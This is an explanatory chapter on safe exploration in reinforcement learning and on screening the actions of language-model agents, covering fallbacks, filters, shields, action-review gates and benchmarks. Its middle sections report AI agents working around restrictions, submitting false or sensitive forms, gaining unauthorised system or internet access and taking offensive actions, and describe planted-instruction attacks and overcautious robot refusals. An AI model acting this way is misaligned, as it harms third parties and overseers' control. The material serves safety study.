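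A test helps only when the agent's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. On the ledge, both models predict the same risk of falling, so the agent would learn nothing about that risk by using the camera. The test must also be harmless. Defecting once to see how an opponent reacts does little harm against tit-for-tat, but against grim trigger it is the mistake the agent wanted to avoid.

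### Switching to a fallback policy

If no test is available, the agent can hand control to a policy that is known to be acceptable. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

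For example, suppose the budget is 5, the agent has used 2, and there is no discounting. The agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5, but not one of 3.5. The estimate includes a penalty wherever an ensemble of models disagrees, so the agent switches to the fallback earlier in unfamiliar places. This matters because a fallback is useful only while it can still prevent the harm. In the gas turbine example, cutting the fuel was the right response, but it came too late once the humming had reached 4.

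An agent with a fallback could rely on it forever and never improve. SOOPER avoids this by training the agent in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends when the fallback would take over and the agent receives a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. The agent so learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the models are uncertain. The data it collects there reduce the pessimistic penalty, so in later episodes it can go further before it has to switch.

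The algorithm provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the fallback meets the limit under every model the agent initially considers, and that these models include the true one. In tests on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in pre-training, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs it stayed within the limit and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback.

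These limits apply to average cost, so they can permit rare disasters. The agent is also reset after each episode. A robot facing a real pit would need to limit its probability of entering particular states and to learn from a single run without resets, and the researchers leave both problems open.

Other methods use a fallback that is safer than required, which leaves the agent room to explore. Suppose the average cost per step may not exceed 0.05, the fallback averages 0.02, and no action can cost more than 1. The agent can then try an arbitrary action on about 3% of steps and still meet the limit. Liaw and Plaut point out that this works only if the harm from a single step has a known bound. If one mistake can cost 1,000 instead of 1, the permitted share drops to 0.003%.

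### Correcting the action with a filter

A fallback replaces the agent's whole plan, which is more than some situations require. If a robot is walking slightly too fast towards a table, it only has to slow down. A safety filter changes the robot's action only as much as needed to keep it safe.

One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than αh per second, where α is a constant that the designer chooses (unrelated to the α in CVaR). If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 0.5, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 20 centimetres away at up to 0.1. If the agent proposes approaching at 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, the filter reduces that speed to 1 metre per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

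Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used such a filter while training robots in simulation. They wanted policies that would remain safe after the filter was removed, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run one on a humanoid robot. They therefore also subtracted reward whenever the agent proposed an action that the filter had to correct. In a navigation task, they counted how often each policy reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random environments:

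| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training. The filter had corrected every dangerous action before it could cause a collision, so nothing in training discouraged the agent from proposing them. Adding the penalty fixed most of this problem. Even so, removing the filter after training raised the best policy's failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

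Yang and colleagues transferred policies trained with both methods to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps that tripped a robot trained without the safety terms. This shows that a policy can still avoid hazards outside the simulator. It is weaker evidence about exploration in the real world, because all the learning took place in simulation and the designers had already specified obstacles and the edge of the next stair as the dangers. A filter also cannot help at the fork, where every slightly adjusted version of the shortcut still leads into the pit.

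### Shields that learn

A shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions instead of adjusting the one it proposes. A conventional shield needs the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Their agent estimates the probabilities as it learns.

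Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm uses the data so far to calculate an interval for each transition probability. It then permits an action if the agent could then keep its chance of entering an unsafe state in the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals and an *optimistic* one uses the best. If an action's risk is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it.

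A robust shield can stop the agent from collecting the data that would relax it, because it blocks actions the agent has hardly tried just as it blocks actions known to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues found that an agent exploring only among permitted actions eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one admissible route. This did little harm in some of their five test environments, where the first route was good enough, but in two others the agent missed better routes.

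Their solution is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This is epsilon-greedy exploration again, with the shield active on the remaining steps. A 100-step episode then has about five unprotected moves, which is acceptable if a violation only spoils one episode but not if it destroys the robot.

In an environment where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes and earned an average reward of 8.3. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent could earn 19.9 at a similar level of risk. Without a shield, it earned 30.4, but almost every episode was unsafe. Because the agent had to estimate the probabilities, it lost more than half of the reward it could have earned at that lower level of risk.

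Robust shields did not always lead to safer policies, either. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and visited it often, which narrowed the intervals there. The route then looked safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. Safety also depended on the shield's horizon. In a task where the more rewarding of two roads is risky, the final policy was unsafe in 40% of episodes with a 75-step horizon and in none with a 100-step horizon.

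### Abstaining

If the agent has no better action, it may be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study this option in a contextual bandit, a simplified problem where the agent meets a new situation each round and its choice does not affect later situations. It can abstain and get a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy and get a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The existing policy works well in familiar situations. The reward for acting can change by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so the distance to the nearest familiar situation limits how bad acting can be.

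They prove that some caution is necessary. If situations can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution cannot always succeed. Suppose that L is 1, the situation is at distance 1,000 in each of 1,000 rounds, and acting is equally likely to earn 1 every time or −999 every time. An agent that ever acts has an expected regret of at least 499.5, and an agent that never acts has one of 500, so both lose at least about half a point per round.

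Their algorithm handles cases in between. It draws a trusted region around familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. The agent therefore makes mistakes on purpose, but only where the distance from familiar situations limits the harm a mistake can do. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

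This takes a lot of data if situations differ in many ways. With 10,000 rounds, the radius is 9.2. The region then contains about 400 cells if one number describes each situation, and about 27,000 if it takes two. The second figure exceeds the number of rounds, so the agent could not try every cell even once. Using the algorithm also requires knowing L, which amounts to knowing how suddenly a situation can turn dangerous.

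Abstaining has to be safe, which is true of a diagnostic program that declines to give an opinion but not of a car that stops on a motorway. The agent in this model also learns nothing when it abstains, because it sees only the reward of the option it chose. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the permanent harm of a trap, since the agent can make up for even a large loss over enough rounds.

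### Asking a person

A mentor can show the agent what to do so that it doesn't have to find out by acting. At the fork, asking a person who knows the shortcut is as useful as the camera and is worth up to 6 points. Someone who has never seen the shortcut can only guess, and a cautious person will send the robot along the known path.

The difficulty is deciding when to ask for help, since an agent that asks at every step has not learned anything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each choice by its probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities over all rounds, so small risks compound.

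They first prove that asking is not enough by itself. If there are many kinds of situation, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another, an agent that asks only occasionally has to guess in most of them. Even with a perfect mentor, it is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn if mistakes were never catastrophic, and an action that the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches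 the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds allows the agent to ask in 10% of them if each situation can be described by one number, and in 72% if it takes ten. This is a worst-case bound, and a real agent might ask much less often, but it does not guarantee that a robot with a camera will soon be able to act without help.

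In that model, as in the bandit, actions do not affect later situations. Plaut and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 and allowed trap states, with no resets and infinitely many possible states. They proved that any algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the simpler model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in the harder one. The agent's average regret and its rate of asking still approach zero.

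The agent is only as safe as its mentor, and these guarantees do not ensure that it will do better. If the mentor always takes the known path, the robot can satisfy the guarantees by doing the same. Kosoy's algorithm can outperform its mentor, but the mentor must never enter a trap and must sometimes take the best action, so the mentor still has to cross the shortcut first. Liaw and Plaut also doubt that every deployed system can have its own supervisor, and an agent may have to act before its supervisor can answer.

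### Expanding from known safe ground

The agent can also postpone the flagged action and explore closer to familiar states, in case what it learns there shows that the action is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced an algorithm of this kind, SafeMDP. The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and can measure how safe each visited state is. It does not know how safe other states are, but safety changes gradually from state to state.

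Suppose a state is safe if its safety value is at least 0, and the value can change by at most 1 per metre. If the agent is confident that the value where it stands is at least 2.5, it can infer that everything within 2.5 metres is safe. The agent adds a state to its permitted region only if it can also reach that state and return through safe states. It then goes to the most uncertain permitted state where a measurement might enlarge the region, takes the measurement and repeats. It estimates values and their uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the data.

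Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. On a simulated 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, their rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 measurements and avoided a crater it could not have left. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early, and one that ignored the slope limit drove into the crater.

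The rover used a safety margin of 1.4 standard deviations, much narrower than the proof requires. For a 95% guarantee, the formula in the proof gives a margin of almost 500 standard deviations by the last measurement, even if its term for how much the measurements can reveal is as low as 1. With a margin that wide, the rover would probably never have left its starting area. The experiment therefore supports the method but not the guarantee. The narrower margin was meant to make each step safe, not the whole run.

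SafeMDP also assumes that the rover always moves as commanded. Shinde and colleagues' method allows for random movement. They tested it on a simulated robot that moved as commanded only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. In 80 trials on eight maps, the robot reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state. An earlier method that did not account for the slipping succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. The guarantee that the robot can return is weaker when it pushes several objects, because a moved object can block the route back.

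The crucial assumption is that changes are gradual, as in a crater whose sides get steeper little by little. A pit with a sharp edge gives the robot no warning. If the shortcut looks the same right up to the pit, measurements from the first few metres will make the robot more confident that the route is safe just before it falls in.

### Overcaution and when to loosen the limits

Refusing an action can lose reward even when nothing visibly goes wrong. If the robot passes the fork ten times and always takes the known path, it collects 100 points. If it runs the test once and acts on the result, its expected total is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 189. A designer who counts only accidents would rate both strategies as perfect. *AgentAbstain* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use software tools, scores together whether an agent acts when it should and whether it holds back when it should.

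Some methods loosen their limits when the agent gets stuck. In continuous environments, Shinde and colleagues multiply the safety margin by 0.99 each time the robot finds nowhere new to explore, down to a fixed minimum. The robot then reached its goal more often. It also committed more violations, but still fewer than with the earlier method. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest the opposite order, starting with an optimistic shield that encourages exploration and then tightening it. The risk is then greatest at the start, when the agent has learned the least, so this order makes sense only where the agent can recover from a violation.

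Getting stuck shows that the limit is preventing progress, but it doesn't show that the unexplored ground is safe. If the designer raises the risk limit for the robot at the fork from 5% to 10%, the robot will cross, but the pit will be just as likely as before. A clear picture from the imperfect camera lets the robot cross under the original limit, so it makes sense to look for a test or a mentor before loosening the limit. If neither exists, Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could report the trade-off to its user before it moves. The user, who would bear the loss, can then decide whether reaching the other side of the shortcut is worth a 10% chance of losing the robot.

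## Screening the actions of agents built on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers turn one into an agent by connecting it to a second program, often called a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a web page, running code or moving a robot arm. The agent reads the result and writes its next command. An agent that tries an unfamiliar tool or website to see what happens is exploring, as the robot at the fork would be if it took the shortcut, but the agent's actions are harder to screen than the robot's.

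### Why screening is harder

An agent with a web browser can type any text into any form, so nobody can list its possible actions beforehand. It may also never see exactly the same page twice, so it can't learn risks by counting what happened in each state. Designers can't mark some states as error states either, because they have no list of states. Instead, they write rules in ordinary language, and a person or another program has to judge whether an action breaks them.

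The harm also falls mostly on other people. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, reports that one of the company's Claude models submitted an invented tip through a police form about unsolved murders. The pit lowers the robot's return by 60 points compared with the known path, but a false tip might not lower the agent's return at all. CVaR and the worst-case criterion are calculated from the return, so they miss any harm it leaves out, however cautious their settings. The designer has to add the harm as a cost or forbid the action.

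Finally, the same model may both propose an action and predict its result. If it mistakes a real form for a practice form, it may propose submitting the form and predict that doing so is harmless. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's evaluation of a system is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that system. The paper also notes that a model can retain everything it needs to predict reward and still lose information it needs to choose a safe action.

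### Removing live consequences

One approach is to train and test the agent in an isolated environment so that its actions can't affect anyone, but this works only if the environment really is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

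An agent in this position has two rival models of its environment, one in which it is simulated and one in which it is real. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the environment is simulated, and an action gains 1 point either way but also does 50 points of harm if the environment is real. The action has an expected value of 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it, while one that assumes the worst case does not. However, recognising the danger may not be enough unless something also makes the agent act on it. When Anthropic added clearer signs to a transcript that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions.

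Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Park explains that, in most cases, Claude could not finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the cases came from evaluations, where Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each run, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 runs.

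Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. But tasks that involve searching for obscure information are hard to reproduce offline. AI companies normally run such tests on the live web, so a company that tests offline can't easily compare its scores with theirs.

OpenAI made a similar change to training. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. Kitson's (2026) *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that models in training now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the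 new barriers and that these models found weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a security test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

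Isolating an agent protects other people only during training. An agent that submits a form to a stored copy of a website harms nobody, but it also doesn't learn how the real recipient would respond, and it will deal with real recipients later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards into three stages: research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. After it passes the first review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

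OpenAI can also stop an agent that is already causing harm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent can submit a form or delete a file much faster than that, so a stop can prevent further harm but may come too late for the first harmful action.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

The other approach is to check each action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

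Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, apply this idea to robots. In their system, a language model called the planner controls a robot arm, but has no standing permission to move it. It needs approval at three gates:

- The *task gate* checks the user's instruction before planning starts. If it rejects the instruction, the task ends.
- The *action gate* checks each action the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to propose another.
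- The *commit gate* pauses a long action just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, because the scene may have changed since the action gate approved the plan.

For example, the task gate would allow an instruction to put a cup of water on a coaster. The action gate would reject a path that carries the cup over a laptop, and the commit gate would check the coaster again before the gripper opened.

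At each gate, a fast model called Jev takes the current camera images and a written safety policy and returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher means safer. The task and action gates require a score above 0.5. The commit gate requires only 0.3, which is surprisingly low for operations that may be irreversible, although the action gate has already approved the action they belong to. Jev doesn't simulate several outcomes or separate the probability of harm from its severity. If it gave the shortcut at the fork a score of 0.6, we couldn't tell from the score whether the danger came from chance or from ignorance.

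### What the gates achieved on RoboRisk

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a physical robot. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Other tasks need a safer route, involve a sudden hazard such as a hand entering the target basket, or contain a planted note with a dangerous instruction. The rest depend on memory, such as an allergy the user mentioned earlier. The researchers counted likely harm as well as actual harm, so a robot that carried a knife over somebody's hand failed even if it did not drop it.

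The experiments covered six models, four in simulation and five on the robot, with three tested in both. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without LEASH, then the result with it. A safe success means the robot completed a safe task without harm, or stopped when it should have.

| Planner | Harm, simulation (%) | Safe success, simulation (%) | Harm, robot (%) | Safe success, robot (%) |
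|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 15.4 → 0 | 69.2 → 84.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4 | 72.1 → 78.6 | 38.5 → 0 | 46.2 → 84.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7 | 23.2 → 51.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8 | 75.0 → 79.7 | 15.4 → 0 | 61.5 → 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.1 → 0 | 53.8 → 84.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.9 → 38.5 | 23.1 → 53.8 |

Harm fell for every planner, and safe successes rose. The simulated results are stronger evidence because they come from 276 runs for each planner and setting, compared with only 13 on the robot. The gates added about four seconds to an average run of four minutes and cost about half a cent.

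The comparison does not show how much the gates themselves contributed, because the planner received the written safety policy in the LEASH runs but not in the baseline runs. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test the parts separately, but their logs show that the policy mattered. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

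For these two planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that the later gates approved were safe. That figure depends partly on how often the planner proposes something unsafe, so it is not a detection rate. If only one proposal in 1,000 were unsafe, a gate that approved everything would also reach 99.9%.

Weak planners are more likely to get an unsafe action past a gate because they propose more of them and try again after each rejection. If a gate misses 2% of unsafe actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is about 18%. Some of GPT-6 Luna's unsafe actions did pass. Gates also can't prevent harm from clumsy movement. Grok 4.7 struck the table and hit a camera, and reviewing its planned actions would not have caught this.

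### Signs of overcaution

When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna instead of Jev to check GPT-6 Astra's actions, the agent still caused no harm in simulation, but safe successes rose from 80.8% to 88.4%. Jev's false alarms therefore probably blocked or disrupted some runs that would have ended well. GPT-6 Luna did well as a reviewer even though it caused the most harm of the four planners in simulation. However, it took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks, so it would have added over three minutes to each run.

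Caution also prevented the physical robot from completing some tasks. With or without LEASH, four of the five planners never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. With LEASH, only these two tasks kept them from a perfect score. In some runs, the robot lifted its arm and then refused, or put the knife down far from the person's hand. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely refused such tasks.

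Whenever a planner requested clarification, the researchers replied only that it had permission to proceed. A real user could have moved the hand or suggested a different place to put the knife.

The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, was even more cautious. It caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed the task safely in only 28% of them. After being told of a peanut allergy, it would not put even an empty plate on the table.

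### Predicting what the computer will do next

A reviewer can also predict an action's consequences before judging it, using a *world model*, which is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. For an agent that uses a computer, a world model might predict that pressing a button will send a message or delete a folder. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes such a system for agents that use phone apps. The system first screens the user's instruction, then predicts the consequences of each proposed action and assesses their risk before the action runs. Earlier world models for websites and apps were used mainly to help agents complete more tasks.

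*SafePred* (2026) does the same for agents that use desktop software and websites. Its world model is a language model. The system blocks bad actions, and the agent can also use the model's predictions to choose a safer one. The experiments measured how often an agent complied with the safety policy and how often it completed its task. The table shows results for long-term risks on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and for WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions.

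| Safeguard | OS-Harm: compliance (%) | OS-Harm: success (%) | WASP: compliance (%) | WASP: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 22.7 | 54.8 | 64.1 |
| Generic defence | 100 | 2.3 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.2 | 6.8 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 100 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

These figures describe whole tasks, so they do not give separate detection and false-alarm rates for individual actions. On WASP, violations fell from 45.2% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%. That would be the detection rate if the agent had attempted the same violations with and without SafePred, but SafePred's advice also changes what the agent attempts. Success also rose, so any false alarms prevented fewer successes than the advice added. The OS-Harm results for long-term risks are weaker evidence about detection, since the agent already complied 93% of the time without a safeguard. The generic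 defence reached full compliance on those risks but completed almost no tasks.

### One judge or several predictions

None of these systems follows the full screening procedure, in which an agent simulates an action under several rival models and compares the results. Anthropic's classifier and each of LEASH's gates rely on one judge. LEASH checks a task at three points, but every check uses the same model and policy, so a hazard that Jev doesn't recognise could pass all three. SeerGuard checks the instruction and the predicted result, but these two checks are not rival predictions of the same action. The SafePred experiments compared world models of different sizes as alternatives, instead of using their disagreement as a warning.

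Zhu and colleagues also tried three reviewers one at a time. Checking a run costs only half a cent, so a designer could afford to use two fast reviewers and block any action that either objects to. Suppose each misses 5% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 0.25% of unsafe actions but flags 9.75% of safe ones. If they make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing. As with ensembles, language models with similar training may share mistakes. Wang and colleagues see the same danger in systems whose parts share data.

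More reviewers also don't help if the danger comes from a sequence of actions. OpenAI found that a model's steps could each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. It paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences. LEASH's action and commit gates receive only the last five actions the robot carried out, so they may approve a step that is dangerous because of something the robot did before those five.

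## Testing whether exploration was safe

Suppose agent X crashes 500 times while learning and never again, while agent Y crashes 5 times while learning and then once in every 1,000 episodes. X does better in a test of the two final policies. But if all the learning happens in the real world, Y does less harm in total unless it runs for more than 495,000 episodes after training. If X learned in a simulator, its 500 crashes hurt nobody and X is the better choice from the start. Anyone judging a system therefore needs to know what happened during learning and where, as well as how the final policy behaves.

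### Counting harm during training

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a standard measure of harm during learning, the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Some researchers had already counted unsafe states throughout training, but there was no agreed way to compare methods. OpenAI's announcement of the accompanying benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), compares the aim to a self-driving car learning to avoid accidents without having any.

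In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area, knocks a fragile vase or touches a moving object. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Ray and colleagues measured return and cost at the end of training, as well as the cost rate. The table shows averages over 18 environments, each as a percentage of the figure for PPO, which ignores costs.

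| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The two Lagrangian methods automatically adjust a penalty for costs during training. They ended with almost no excess cost, but their cost rate over all of training was about a quarter of PPO's. Part of that cost was within the limit. They also earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return.

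Ray and colleagues acknowledge that cost rate does not show when harm happened. An agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 per episode has the same rate as one whose cost is always 25. A long run can also dilute early harm. If an agent crashes 1,000 times in its first million steps, nine million harmless steps then cut its rate by a factor of ten, although the total is still 1,000 crashes. A tester should therefore report the total cost and when it occurred, along with the rate.

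### Current benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark with similar tasks, as the most widely used for safe control in continuous environments. In a typical recent use, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a new algorithm on ten of the benchmark's tasks, mostly with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and reports means and standard deviations over six training runs.

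CRAX is a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which cuts a full evaluation from almost a year to two weeks. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 tests in all. A method passed a test if its final policy's average cost stayed below 25.

| Algorithm | Tests passed | Tests with the highest reward among methods that passed |
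|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |

FOCOPS restricts how far each update can change the policy, and P3O raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was more reliably safe than either, but it rarely earned the most reward. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even PPO, which had no limit. These scores cover only the final policy, and the paper reports violations during training separately.

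Other recent measures cover only part of training. *CSPO* (2026) skips the first 30%, then measures how often the average cost exceeds the limit, how quickly the algorithm brings it back down and how much reward it keeps in the meantime. *SteinGate* (2026) gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last 20%. These measures are useful for judging whether an algorithm has stabilized, but they are poor measures of safe exploration because they leave out the period when the agent knows least.

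### Worst runs, lost reward and interruptions

A policy can have an acceptable average cost and still fail badly in a single episode. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the usual protocol for agents that learn from recorded data, under which a policy counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit. It runs 20 test episodes for each of three trained policies. With a limit of 10, a policy would pass if it incurred a cost of 200 in one episode and zero in the other 19. The paper acknowledges that this protocol doesn't test whether the agent satisfies its constraints in every state.

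Averaging over training runs has the same effect. If nine runs end with a cost of 10 and the tenth with 150, the average is 24, just under a limit of 25. A tester should show every run, or at least the worst one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* partly does this by reporting the largest cost recorded at any point in training. But each of its measurements normally averages 128 trajectories, so one terrible trajectory could still go unnoticed.

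The number of training runs also affects how precisely a final score can be estimated. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to have such similar scores that the interval was narrower than with 20 runs.

Measuring how much reward is lost to safety requires a baseline, such as an unshielded agent or one whose shield uses the true transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues used both, and also recorded how often their shield found no action below its risk limit. A high rate can mean that the environment is dangerous or that the shield has too little information. Comparing it with the rate for the shield that uses the true probabilities helps to tell which.

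Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey of safe world models, which covers 163 works, recommends recording safe stops, human interventions and failed recoveries separately, along with near misses. It also recommends stating the unit of exposure. Two collisions in 1,000 episodes is one collision per 5 kilometres if the robot stops after 10 metres each time, but one per 500 kilometres if it drives a kilometre each time.

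### What a clean record proves

If a robot's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n this is about 5%, so n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Twenty clean episodes are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. Keeping the risk of any crash in 10,000 episodes below 1% requires a crash probability of about one in a million per episode. Showing this by testing alone would take three million clean episodes. For n episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The tester also has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because restarting the count after every failure will eventually produce a clean record for almost any robot.

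The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Three hundred crossings of one shortcut are good evidence about that shortcut, but they count as only one observation of shortcuts in general. To show that fewer than 1% of shortcuts contain a pit, the robot would need to safely cross about 300 different ones. Even if we treat the 13 harmless runs on a physical robot in Zhu and colleagues' RoboRisk tests as independent, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

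Comparing two systems takes still more data. If a safeguard halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 trials with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a small simulated environment, Brorholt and colleagues instead used the true transition probabilities to calculate exactly how likely the final policy was to produce an unsafe episode. This method can't be used for a real street because those probabilities are unknown.

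### What a detector's flags are worth

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

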